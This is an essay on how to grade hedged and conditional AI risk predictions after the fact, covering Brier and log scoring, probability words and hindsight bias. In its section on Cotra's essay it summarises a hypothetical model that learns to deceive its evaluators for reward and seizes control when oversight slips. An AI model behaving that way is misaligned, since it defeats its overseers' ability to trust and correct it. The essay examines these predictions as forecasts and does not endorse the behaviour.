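# Scoring hedged and conditional AI risk predictions after the fact

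## What a conditional AI risk prediction says and how forecasts are scored

A conditional prediction is a claim that an outcome will occur if a stated condition holds. Much of the argument over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of such claims. Some writers expect a failure once systems reach a certain level of capability, others expect one unless developers take particular precautions, and critics make their own forecasts about what will not happen. Few of these predictions include a date or a probability. Readers who check them years later must first settle what each writer committed to, and then compare it with events.

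### Cotra's essay and the four parts of a claim

An essay of July 2022, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, makes a good model case because Cotra listed the assumptions behind her conclusion. Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. By transformative AI she meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in scientific and technological research. She concluded that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests, is "more likely than not" to take over from humanity if three assumptions all hold:

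- AI companies race forward. They train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- Human feedback on diverse tasks, which Cotra shortens to HFDT, scales far. HFDT means training one large neural network on many kinds of difficult work, with rewards that come from human judgements and other measures of performance. On this assumption, bigger models and harder tasks are enough to produce systems that advance frontier science on their own, with no change in the basic strategy.
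- Safety effort is naive. Companies work hard to make models behave well in day-to-day situations but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra did not assert that all three assumptions were true. She adopted the racing and naive-safety assumptions "not because I believe they are true" but as a starting point for discussing how to reduce the risk. She added that both might end up accurate. She thought the scaling assumption was plausible enough to examine, but she did not defend it.

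Saying that Cotra predicted an AI takeover leaves out the condition, which can make a large difference. Suppose, for illustration, that someone in 2022 put the chance of all three assumptions holding at 20%. A 50% chance of takeover given those assumptions would then add only ten percentage points to that person's overall estimate of takeover. Any further risk would have to come from cases where at least one assumption fails, which the headline claim doesn't cover.

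Claims of this kind have up to four parts. The condition, or antecedent, is the "if" part, here the three assumptions taken together. The outcome is what the writer expects to follow, here a takeover, which Cotra describes as a possibly violent uprising or coup by AI systems. The hedge is the word or phrase that weakens the claim. "More likely than not" is the most exact of several hedges in the essay. Cotra also calls takeover the "best-guess default", and near the end she writes that she is not confident that even her narrow claim is right. The fourth part is the deadline, and Cotra set none for a takeover. She did write that the world "could plausibly" develop transformative AI in the coming 15 to 30 years, roughly 2037 to 2052, but that window is for developing the technology, and "could plausibly" is a weaker hedge than "more likely than not".

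Most of the essay is a story about an invented company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Cotra labels two steps of the story as premises, that Magma trains Alex with HFDT and that Alex becomes a competent, creative planner. She derives three consequences from them. Alex comes to understand its own training process, it learns to appear well behaved while deceiving its evaluators wherever that earns more reward, and it moves to seize control once human control slips. Only these consequences are predictions, so a resolver, the person or panel who decides how a prediction turned out, should not give Cotra credit merely because AI models later became good planners. The resolver also should not mark her down because no company resembles Magma, since she wrote that the scenario was very unlikely to happen in its exact form. Researchers can test for the first two consequences, self-knowledge and deception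 of evaluators, well before any takeover.

### Three common forms, and why writers use them

A threshold condition is met when AI systems reach some level of capability. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) uses one in its central thesis, that if any group anywhere builds an artificial superintelligence with methods and understanding remotely like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The claim has no hedge and no date. A resolver could easily overlook the condition about methods, but a superintelligence built in a quite different way would not test the claim.

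A countermeasure condition limits a prediction to cases where people have not taken certain safety measures. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that "without substantial effort to prevent it", artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn to pursue goals that conflict with human interests. They define AGI as AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks, but their statement of the risk doesn't specify how much effort is substantial. Cotra's naive-safety assumption is the same kind of condition, but Cotra describes more fully which measures count as basic.

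The weakest form is a bare hedge. Stephen Hawking told the BBC in December 2014 that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (*Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). Taken literally, "could" is true whether the probability is one in two or one in a million, and no number of years without such a catastrophe would contradict it.

Critics hedge too. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun judged it "unlikely" that people will unwittingly end up under the control of machines, again with no date or number. Their closing paragraph makes a much stronger claim, that "Even in the worst case, the robots will remain under our command". A scorer would have to choose between the two sentences. LeCun also used a threshold in 2024 when, according to Slashdot's *AI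 Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, he replied to a call for urgent work on controlling superhuman AI that the field first needed a hint of a design for "a system smarter than a house cat". His reply is more advice than forecast, but "smarter than a house cat" needs a definition as much as "superintelligence" does.

Some of this vagueness comes from the subject rather than from evasion. The danger is expected from systems that do not yet exist, and a writer may have a view about how one would behave without knowing when anyone will build it. Similarly, an engineer can say that a bridge will fail under a forty-tonne lorry without knowing when one will cross. Ngo and colleagues defend informal argument on the related grounds that neural networks are close to black boxes, so nobody can formally verify their behaviour in advance, and that new properties may appear with little warning.

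Stating conditions also keeps different disagreements from being confused. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, notes in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI run from about 1% to about 99%. He finds this range unsurprising, given how little anyone knows about when such AI will arrive, how far safety research will have progressed by then and how seriously people will take the problem. He responds with "nearcasting", asking how things would go if transformative AI arrived in a world much like the present one. He likens it to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up. Cotra made her assumptions for the same reason. In her experience, conversations about the chance of a takeover kept turning into conversations about how people would react to warning signs.

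The other motive is practical. Yudkowsky and Soares write that superintelligence "doesn't exist yet, and its creation can yet be prevented", and they wrote the book to help prevent it. The philosopher Hans Jonas made the general point in a line that appears in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". Jonas thought it would be a great injustice to mock the alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly. He is partly right. If people heed a warning, they may remove the condition it depends on, and then the absence of disaster is no evidence against it. But the same defence can be made for a warning that was wrong from the start, so telling the two apart requires checking separately whether people acted.

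### Resolution and calibration

Forecasting platforms avoid most of these difficulties by settling the wording first. Metaculus, an online platform that collects and scores probability forecasts, requires questions worded so that a community of readers could apply the terms the same way before and after the event. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and prefers to ask what score the country will get in a named report for a named year. Resolving a question means officially deciding how it turned out. A yes-or-no question normally resolves as Yes or No, but if the condition of a conditional question is not met, Metaculus annuls the question and does not score it. A prediction in an old essay has no such rules, and if it also has no deadline, it may be too early to call it right or wrong.

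A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of resolved forecasts, so a single claim at 70% cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated, whatever happens.

Calibration is also not enough by itself. If fifty of a hundred events occur, a forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated. So is one who says 90% for fifty of the events, of which 45 occur, and 10% for the rest, of which five occur. But the second forecaster knew more, and a scoring rule, which turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, gives that forecaster a better score.

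### The Brier score and the log score

The two most widely used rules for yes-or-no questions are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give the definitions:

Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

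Log score = −log(probability given to what actually happened)

Both are penalties, so lower is better. Under the Brier score, the forecaster who always said 50% in the example above averages 0.25 and the better-informed one 0.09. (Some sources flip the sign of the log score so that higher is better. And Brier's original version, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out, ran from 0 to 2, twice the figure now in common use, so published scores need checking before anyone compares them.)

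Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a certain safety failure will appear in a company's models by the end of a given year. If it appears, the Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the log score, using natural logarithms, is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. If it does not, the Brier score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and the log score is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) describes the information-theoretic interpretation of the log score as a measure of how much one learns from the event. In base 2, this forecaster would learn about half a bit if the failure appeared and about 1.7 bits if it did not.

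The table shows whether the forecaster would have done better to state a probability other than 70%. It gives the scores for several stated probabilities and the average penalty that someone who truly believes 70% should expect from each.

| Stated probability | Brier if it happens | Brier if not | Expected Brier | Log if it happens | Log if not | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
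| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

Under both rules, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe, whatever that probability is. If a forecaster believes *q* and states *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which equals (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, and the first is zero only when *p* = *q*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other answer does equally well. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the benefit as an implicit enforcement of honest and careful forecasts.

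Plausible scoring rules can fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a naive rule that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the correct answer, with higher scores being better. Under this rule, a person who believes 70% expects a score of 0.58 from saying 70% and 0.70 from saying 100%. Anyone who thinks one answer is more likely than the other therefore maximizes their expected score by claiming certainty.

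Most after-the-fact verdicts on AI predictions mark them simply right or wrong, based only on which side of 50% the forecaster was on. A writer who said "more likely than not" gets the same mark as one who said "certain". Forecasters can't expect to score better by misstating their probability, but exaggerating it doesn't lower their score either, so *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* classes this zero-one score as proper but not strictly proper.

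The choice between Brier and log scoring matters most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, while the log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% raises the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. A 100% forecast that fails receives an infinite penalty, which Metaculus avoids by restricting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. An unhedged prediction such as "everyone will die" or "will remain under our command" would also receive an infinite penalty if a scorer read it as a probability of one and it proved false.

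The Brier and log scores can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose nine out of ten events occur. A forecaster who gave each event 99% averages 0.098 on the Brier score, slightly better than the 0.100 of one who gave each 80%. On the log score the order reverses, 0.47 against 0.36, because the log score penalises the one confident miss much more heavily. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. A resolver should therefore name the rule before computing any scores, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that favours their preferred side.

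These formulas can't take a sentence from an essay as input. The resolver first has to extract the claim by specifying its condition, outcome and deadline and putting a number on its hedge. This step needs some protection from hindsight bias, the tendency to overstate how foreseeable a known outcome was, because a resolver who knows the outcome will read "could" as a bold forecast or an empty one, whichever suits. The resolver then judges whether the condition held, meaning that the capability arrived and the countermeasures were missing. Only after that can the claim be scored. The last step is to ask how informative the claim was, since a forecast that every informed person would have made at the time can get an excellent Brier score and still reveal almost nothing about whose view of AI was better.

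## Extracting the claim and putting a number on its hedge

Authors revise their predictions, so a resolver should start from a dated copy of the text. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 with a forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. According to Dan Luu, who has graded the records of many futurists, Ehrlich changed the wording to "1970s and 1980s" when the famines didn't come, and later denied having made predictions at all. A resolver working from the later edition would be grading an easier claim. Web pages are worse, since they can change without a new edition.

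### Building the list

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis once credited the inventor Ray Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, citing a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu retrieved an archived copy of the list from the time Diamandis wrote and scored it at 7%. Luu attributes the high accuracy that futurists claim for themselves to two habits. They make vague predictions and take credit for anything that resembles them, and they make many predictions but count only the successes. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right is 4% accurate but can build a reputation on those 20. An opponent can mislead in the same way by counting only the failures. Listing every prediction in the text before grading any of them guards against both kinds of selective counting.

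*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Karnofsky commissioned the research group Arb to do this with the predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because their fame comes from their fiction and has little to do with whether their forecasts came true. Arb excluded the fiction, collected 475 files covering about a third of their nonfiction, and searched them by pattern-matching and by hand for anything predictive.

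Even after a thorough search, the resolver has to decide what counts as one prediction. In a 1986 book, Clarke wrote that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would be working as undersea explorers, crime fighters, construction workers, nuclear plant inspectors and companions, among other jobs. Arb gave each of these five jobs its own row and marked four right and one wrong, so a single idea about robots earned Clarke four successes. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had the same problem when he asked a language model, GPT-4o, to extract the predictions from one Asimov article. The count varied from 6 to 17 between runs. A later model, o1, was steadier at 12 to 17, but it still seemed to bundle statements that Arb had listed separately. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can settle how finely to divide a paragraph, so the resolver has to choose a rule and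 write it down. One sensible rule is to merge claims that the same piece of evidence would settle.

The list should also leave out sentences that were never predictions. Arb's file on Clarke lists flying cars as a failed forecast, based partly on a simile in which unstable atoms careen around a cell like teenagers in "stolen stratocruisers". It lists another failure based on an invented patient who begins "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, at the age of 92. Clarke may well have expected something of the kind, but he was illustrating a possible future, not predicting when a treatment would arrive.

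AI scenarios pose this problem on a larger scale. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, narrates the arrival of superintelligence in detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains that the team tried to give what it thought most likely on the main points, such as timelines, misalignment and government involvement. It then filled in details that it considered individually unlikely. The story gives its AIs one specific set of goals, for example, which Lifland recalls the team thought was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. He also explains why a scenario can't take the most likely step every time. Suppose a dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. A realistic story therefore needs a few surprises,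 each of which will probably be wrong as written.

One way to sort the sentences is to ask what the author would have to concede if each one proved false. If a premise such as Cotra's racing assumption proves false, the prediction that depends on it is no longer tested, and if an illustration proves false, the author concedes nothing. A sentence belongs on the list only if its proving false would mean the author was wrong about the future.

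### The letter of the text and the author's intent

The literal meaning of many entries on the list will differ a little from the point the author was making. In *Systematizing Epistemics*, David Manheim compares the resulting choice to one in accounting, where some systems try to cover every case in advance with detailed rules, while others state a few principles, such as consistency and full disclosure, and leave the details to judgement. Forecasting platforms lean towards rules. That suits forecasters, who want to know exactly what they are betting on, but readers of forecasts usually care more about the underlying question. For example, a question meant to forecast how many people would catch COVID-19 in early 2020 might turn out to have mostly measured how quickly tests became available.

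Manheim proposes that intent should decide between readings only when the wording is ambiguous. He admits that clear wording can still fail to capture the intent. For example, a question about whether Democrats would pass a gun bill, H.R. 2280, with 51 Senate votes is clear, but it resolves as No if Congress puts the same provisions into another bill. He would prefer to ask about "a bill such as H.R.2280", even though that would lead to more argument over the answer.

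A commenter on the post objected that wording can be clear to one person and not to another, citing a question that its author thought was unambiguous but another forecaster did not. The commenter also doubted that case-by-case judgement can work outside a small group of like-minded people, and thought the uncertainty it creates for forecasters outweighs its benefits. Manheim agreed that the boundaries are tricky.

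The objection about uncertainty matters less for old essays, because nobody staked points or money on their exact wording. The worry about judgement matters more, because hindsight can easily bias a ruling on what the author "really meant". A reasonable compromise is to follow Manheim's two rules but accept evidence of intent only from documents written before the outcome, such as the rest of the essay, its footnotes and the author's replies to critics at the time. By that standard, the numerical forecasts published alongside *AI 2027* are better evidence than anything Lifland said in a later interview.

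### Grading *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly a researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and urged the United States to treat the technology as a matter of national security. Two years later a grader who maintains a running scorecard of the essay sorted eight of its predictions as follows:

- On track (3): models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026, effective computing power keeps growing at the predicted rate, and investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars.
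- Wrong (1): open-source AI fades, and proprietary algorithms give the United States a durable lead.
- Open (2): AGI arrives by 2027, and the US government starts a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028.
- Too early to grade (2): an intelligence explosion follows between 2027 and 2029, and superintelligence brings a decisive advantage in the 2030s.

Where the essay was ambiguous, the grader used the meaning a careful reader would have taken from it in 2024, even if a narrower one would have been easier to defend afterwards. Other people can check this reading against the text, unlike the author's private intent.

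The rule decided the one "wrong" verdict. By mid-2026 the best open models were about three to six months behind the proprietary frontier and far cheaper. Read narrowly, Aschenbrenner's claim was only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which they did. The grader chose the broader reading because it underlies the essay's policy advice that laboratories should guard their algorithms and model weights like state secrets. A commenter replied that this was a miss but not a clear one, since the open models still lagged and investors were paying heavily for the lead. The grader granted that "open source fades" and "the lead will not last" are different claims, and that the first could be wrong while the second remained unsettled. The grader had stated in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two consecutive model generations would reopen the verdict.

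Most of this disagreement arises because the list put two predictions in one row. In separate rows, the first would be wrong and the second undecided. The grader's reason for the broader reading is also weaker than it looks. If an argument needs the broader claim to work, that is some evidence that its author believed the claim, but authors sometimes assert less than their conclusions require.

The grader acknowledged another bias that is harder to remove. Concrete predictions are the easiest to grade, so a scorecard favours quantities such as computing power and spending over the strategic claims that may matter more. None of the eight rows covers whether people can keep control of systems smarter than themselves, although the essay has a chapter on the problem. Most predictions about AI risk are of this less concrete kind. A resolver who grades only the easy rows could produce an accurate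 record of someone's views on chip spending but capture little of their views on AI risk.

### Claims too vague to resolve

Karnofsky's tables give some idea of how often old predictions can't be clearly scored as right or wrong. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, Arb classed 14 of Asimov's 66, 48 of Clarke's 325 and 7 of Heinlein's 67 as ambiguous or near misses, about 15% overall. The accuracy rates leave these cases out, which matters more than their 15% share suggests. Asimov's published rate is 44%, but it would be 35% with all 14 counted as wrong and 56% with all 14 counted as right. For his predictions about technology alone, 8 of 23 were ambiguous, and the published 73% could be anything from 48% to 83%.

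The 15% is rough, because the category combines unclear wording with claims that were clear and nearly right. It also leaves out some vague claims. Prompted by military robots, Clarke said that "we should start worrying about a higher level of values", and Arb marked this as correct while noting that it was "almost too vague to mean anything". The remark is also advice, so perhaps it should not have been on the list.

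Organised forecasting exercises have the same trouble. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, concluded that he couldn't learn much from old forecasts made ten or more years ahead, and the first of his seven reasons was imprecise wording. He gives no percentage, but his examples range from precise to vague. A 1987 forecast that 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991 comes true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Luu similarly judged the trend forecaster John Naisbitt's predictions, and most of Alvin Toffler's, too vague to score.

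Muehlhauser points out that a vague forecast can still be plainly true or false if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. To check this, the resolver writes out two or three readings that a careful reader of the time might have held, and replaces the vague terms in each with tests that different people can apply and agree on. If the readings agree, the claim resolves. If they disagree, the claim stays on the list as too vague to resolve, and the resolver reports how many such claims there were, because dropping them without saying so would reward the vaguest writers.

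### What readers take probability words to mean

A claim with a clear outcome still needs a probability before anyone can score it, and the choice of probability can change how the forecast is judged. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, contained a long list of forecasts, and a later assessment judged about 45% of them accurate. Muehlhauser read the forecasts as carrying 90% to 95% confidence and concluded that the book was grossly overconfident. Karnofsky was more impressed, because he considers whether forecasters were overconfident separately from whether they could make interesting predictions with a fair chance of being right. With a 45% success rate, assigning 90% to every forecast gives an average Brier score of 0.45, while assigning 50% gives 0.25.

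The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran into this problem in March 1951, when one of its estimates called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a senior State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had assumed something much lower. When Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence with him, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

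Kent responded with a scale of five bands, each with its own wording. He left "possible", "could", "may" and "might" off the scale and reserved them for cases where the evidence did not support any odds. They would mean only that something was neither certain nor impossible. He also wanted to ban phrases such as "serious possibility", which make "possibility" sound as if it carries odds. Colleagues he called the "poets" thought the scale gave language a bogus precision, and the agency never adopted it.

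At about the same time, Wark tested what such words conveyed in practice. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, he asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to put a percentage on 41 expressions. He counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers fell within ten points of the most common one. The table compares some of the analysts' answers with Kent's bands and, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the same word, with its fixed scale.

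| Expression | 1964 scale | IPCC scale | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within ten points of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain(ly) | 87–99% | – | 90% | 99% |
| Probable, probably | 63–87% | – | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 66–100% | 70% | 83% |
| Better than even chance | – | – | 60% | 78% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 0–33% | 20% | 80% |
| May | no odds | – | 50% | 73% |
| Could | no odds | – | 50% | 60% |
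| Possibly | no odds | – | 50% | 53% |

Analysts mostly agreed on "likely" and "probably", so a resolver can give these words a number with some confidence. The 50% for "could" and "possibly" is much less informative than it looks, because Wark recorded the midpoint when a respondent marked a range. Someone who thought "possible" meant anything from 10% to 90% was counted as answering 50%.

Wark also tested a few conditional sentences, which resemble AI risk predictions more closely. In one, an economy would "probably" continue on its course, barring some development. The most common answer was 80%, the same as for "probably will" alone, but 71% of analysts answered within ten points of it, compared with 85% for "probably will". Perhaps some respondents assumed the exception would not occur, while others allowed for the chance that it would. A resolver needs the probability that assumes no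 exception, because the resolver tests the condition separately later.

The people in these surveys shared a profession, and ordinary readers may differ more. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* (2019) repeated the exercise online, mainly with undergraduates. It reports the median answer for each word and the range of the middle half of answers, which are convenient for a resolver to use. Anecdotally, a commenter at Econlib (2015) found that "I think so" meant 25% to him and 90% to his wife.

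The IPCC avoids the problem by announcing its scale and having its authors follow it. Under the version quoted in another comment at Econlib, "unlikely" means 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. The upper half mirrors the lower, so "likely" means 66–100%. The ranges overlap, so all three "unlikely" phrases correctly describe an event with a 1% chance. The scale is right for reading an IPCC report but poor for reading an essayist who never adopted it, because its range for "likely" extends to 100%, and a single failed prediction scored at 100% brings an infinite log penalty.

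The resolver should look first for a number elsewhere in the same text, then for a scale that the author adopted, and finally to surveys. Surveys support a range rather than a single figure, and reasonable ranges would be 60–85% for "likely" or "probably", 50–70% for "more likely than not" and 10–40% for "unlikely". These bounds are judgement calls, and Muehlhauser wanted more validation before relying on one proposed method of inferring probabilities from forecasters' language. Publishing the range lets readers substitute their own.

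### "Could", "plausibly" and "by default"

These three hedges are common in writing about AI risk, and the surveys help little with them.

"Could" should normally get no number. A resolver can record a bare "could", such as Hawking's, only as a claim that the outcome is possible, which still contradicts anyone who said it was impossible. A firmer statement nearby may carry the main claim, as "more likely than not" does in Cotra's essay. If a resolver insists on a range, Wark's graph for "possibly" suggests about 10% to 80%, which is so wide that it is hardly worth scoring. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.81 at 10% and 0.04 at 80%. If it does not, the scores are 0.01 and 0.64. A resolver who always chose the more favorable end after the outcome was known would make any writer look like an excellent forecaster.

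"Plausibly" is a little stronger because it suggests that the writer has reasons, but it doesn't mean that the event is more likely than not. A resolver therefore shouldn't treat Cotra's "could plausibly" window as a confident forecast. Adding an adverb makes the odds even less clear. Aschenbrenner's "strikingly plausible", like "serious possibility", adds emphasis to a word that has no agreed odds. The two-year scorecard lists the claim as "AGI by 2027", without the hedge.

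"By default" is mainly a condition. "By default, advanced AI will deceive its overseers" says what happens if nobody makes a particular effort to prevent it, so the phrase belongs in the "if" part as a countermeasure condition. The probability then has to come from the rest of the sentence, in this case from "will", which Wark's respondents put at 90% or more. The claim by Ngo and colleagues has the same kind of condition, but its verb is "could", which gives no probability. Some writers use "by default" loosely to mean "most likely". If the text fits both readings, the resolver should keep both, because they can lead to different verdicts when people have taken precautions.

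### A score at both ends of the range

Clarke's 1986 book supplies an example that has already resolved. He wrote that it was "unlikely that IMAX will ever be used in its current form for theatrical films". Arb marked this wrong, with the same zero it gave to predictions that had no hedge. Accept that the event happened, and read "unlikely" as 10–40%:

| Probability Clarke gave the event | Brier score | Log score |
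|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| For comparison: 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| For comparison: 0% ("it will never happen") | 1.00 | infinite |

Clarke scores worse than a coin flip at both ends of the 10–40% range, so the exact meaning of "unlikely" affects only how badly he missed. The Brier penalty more than doubles as the probability falls from 40% to 10%. Assigning him 0% would treat him as certain, which he was not. The same range would apply to Zador and LeCun's "unlikely".

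Aschenbrenner's claim gives a different result. "Strikingly plausible" can be read as 20–80%, the spread that Kent found for "serious possibility". If 2027 ends without AGI, the Brier score is 0.04 at 20%, which is better than the 0.25 for a coin flip, and 0.64 at 80%, which is much worse. If AGI does arrive in time, the two scores are swapped. In either case, the resolver should publish both scores and say that the hedge was too vague to show whether he beat a coin flip, which an average would conceal.

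## Guarding against hindsight bias before looking at the outcome

Anyone who reads "strikingly plausible" in 2028 will know whether AGI arrived by 2027, and that knowledge will affect what the phrase seems to have meant. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. Asking people to ignore what they know barely reduces it, so a resolver needs a procedure that controls what each person knows and when they learn it.

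### What a known outcome does to judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, reports the founding experiments on hindsight bias. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with a final sentence stating how the event ended, but each group was given a different ending, and only one was true. All five groups then estimated, from the passage, how probable each ending had been.

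| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, subjects gave the reported ending a higher probability, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

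The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to the passage, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won rated this fact 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. A resolver who reads an essay after a failure can make the same mistake, by treating the paragraph that comes closest to describing the failure as the essay's main point.

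In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have done without knowing the ending. Knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed what others who didn't know the ending had answered, which resembles a resolver's attempt to work out how a claim looked at the time. The increase was 8.7 points. Neither increase was significantly smaller than the 10.8 points found in the first experiment.

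Resolvers usually give verdicts instead of percentages, and a modest shift in probability can change many verdicts. The LessWrong post *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski on whether a city was negligent in not hiring someone to watch a drawbridge that could cause a flood. The instructions defined negligence as ignoring a foreseeable chance of flooding above 10%. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Among those who also knew a flood had occurred, 57% found the city negligent. In a third group, who knew about the flood and were explicitly warned against hindsight bias, 56% did.

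*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found a moderate average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. In an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. That converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, which is close to the later result. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events than for general-knowledge questions, which is mildly reassuring for resolvers. But studies that tried to reduce the bias did not show smaller effects than the others.

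Replications of the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. A 2021 replication of the second experiment, with 890 participants, found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed. These failures are a reason not to rely on the exact figures from 1975, though the meta-analyses leave little doubt that the bias exists.

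### Forecasters misremember their own forecasts

Fischhoff's students had made no forecasts of the events they judged. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974; published as a journal article in 1975), Fischhoff and Beyth tested people who had made forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall or reconstruct those probabilities, and then to say which outcomes had occurred.

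For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. For events they believed had not happened, 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could be chance. A line fitted to the median answers suggests that students tended to remember a 50% forecast as roughly 73% if they thought the event had happened and roughly 39% if they thought it had not.

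The students also forgot most of their surprises. They believed that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance at all had happened. But by their remembered forecasts, very few of the events they had rated below 30% had happened. Forgetting such surprises hides the mistakes that the log score penalizes most. An author's honest recollection of how confident they were in 2022 is therefore poor evidence, and its errors will tend to favour the author.

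### How much of the shift is reasonable

The philosopher Kevin Dorst argues in *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* that some upward revision of remembered confidence is rational. People rarely know exactly how confident they were, so if they trust their own judgement, learning that an event happened is evidence that they had expected it. For example, Dorst asks readers to guess how likely his brother thinks it is that Dorst likes broccoli, then tells them that he likes it. Readers should raise their guess, because there was a good chance that the brother knew.

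In symbols, let P(e) be the probability that someone originally gave to an event *e*, and let E stand for that person's best estimate of a quantity. Dorst proves that

E(P(e) | e) > E(P(e))

holds exactly when P(e) has a positive covariance with the truth of *e*, which means that the person expects their probability to have been higher if the event is one that happens.

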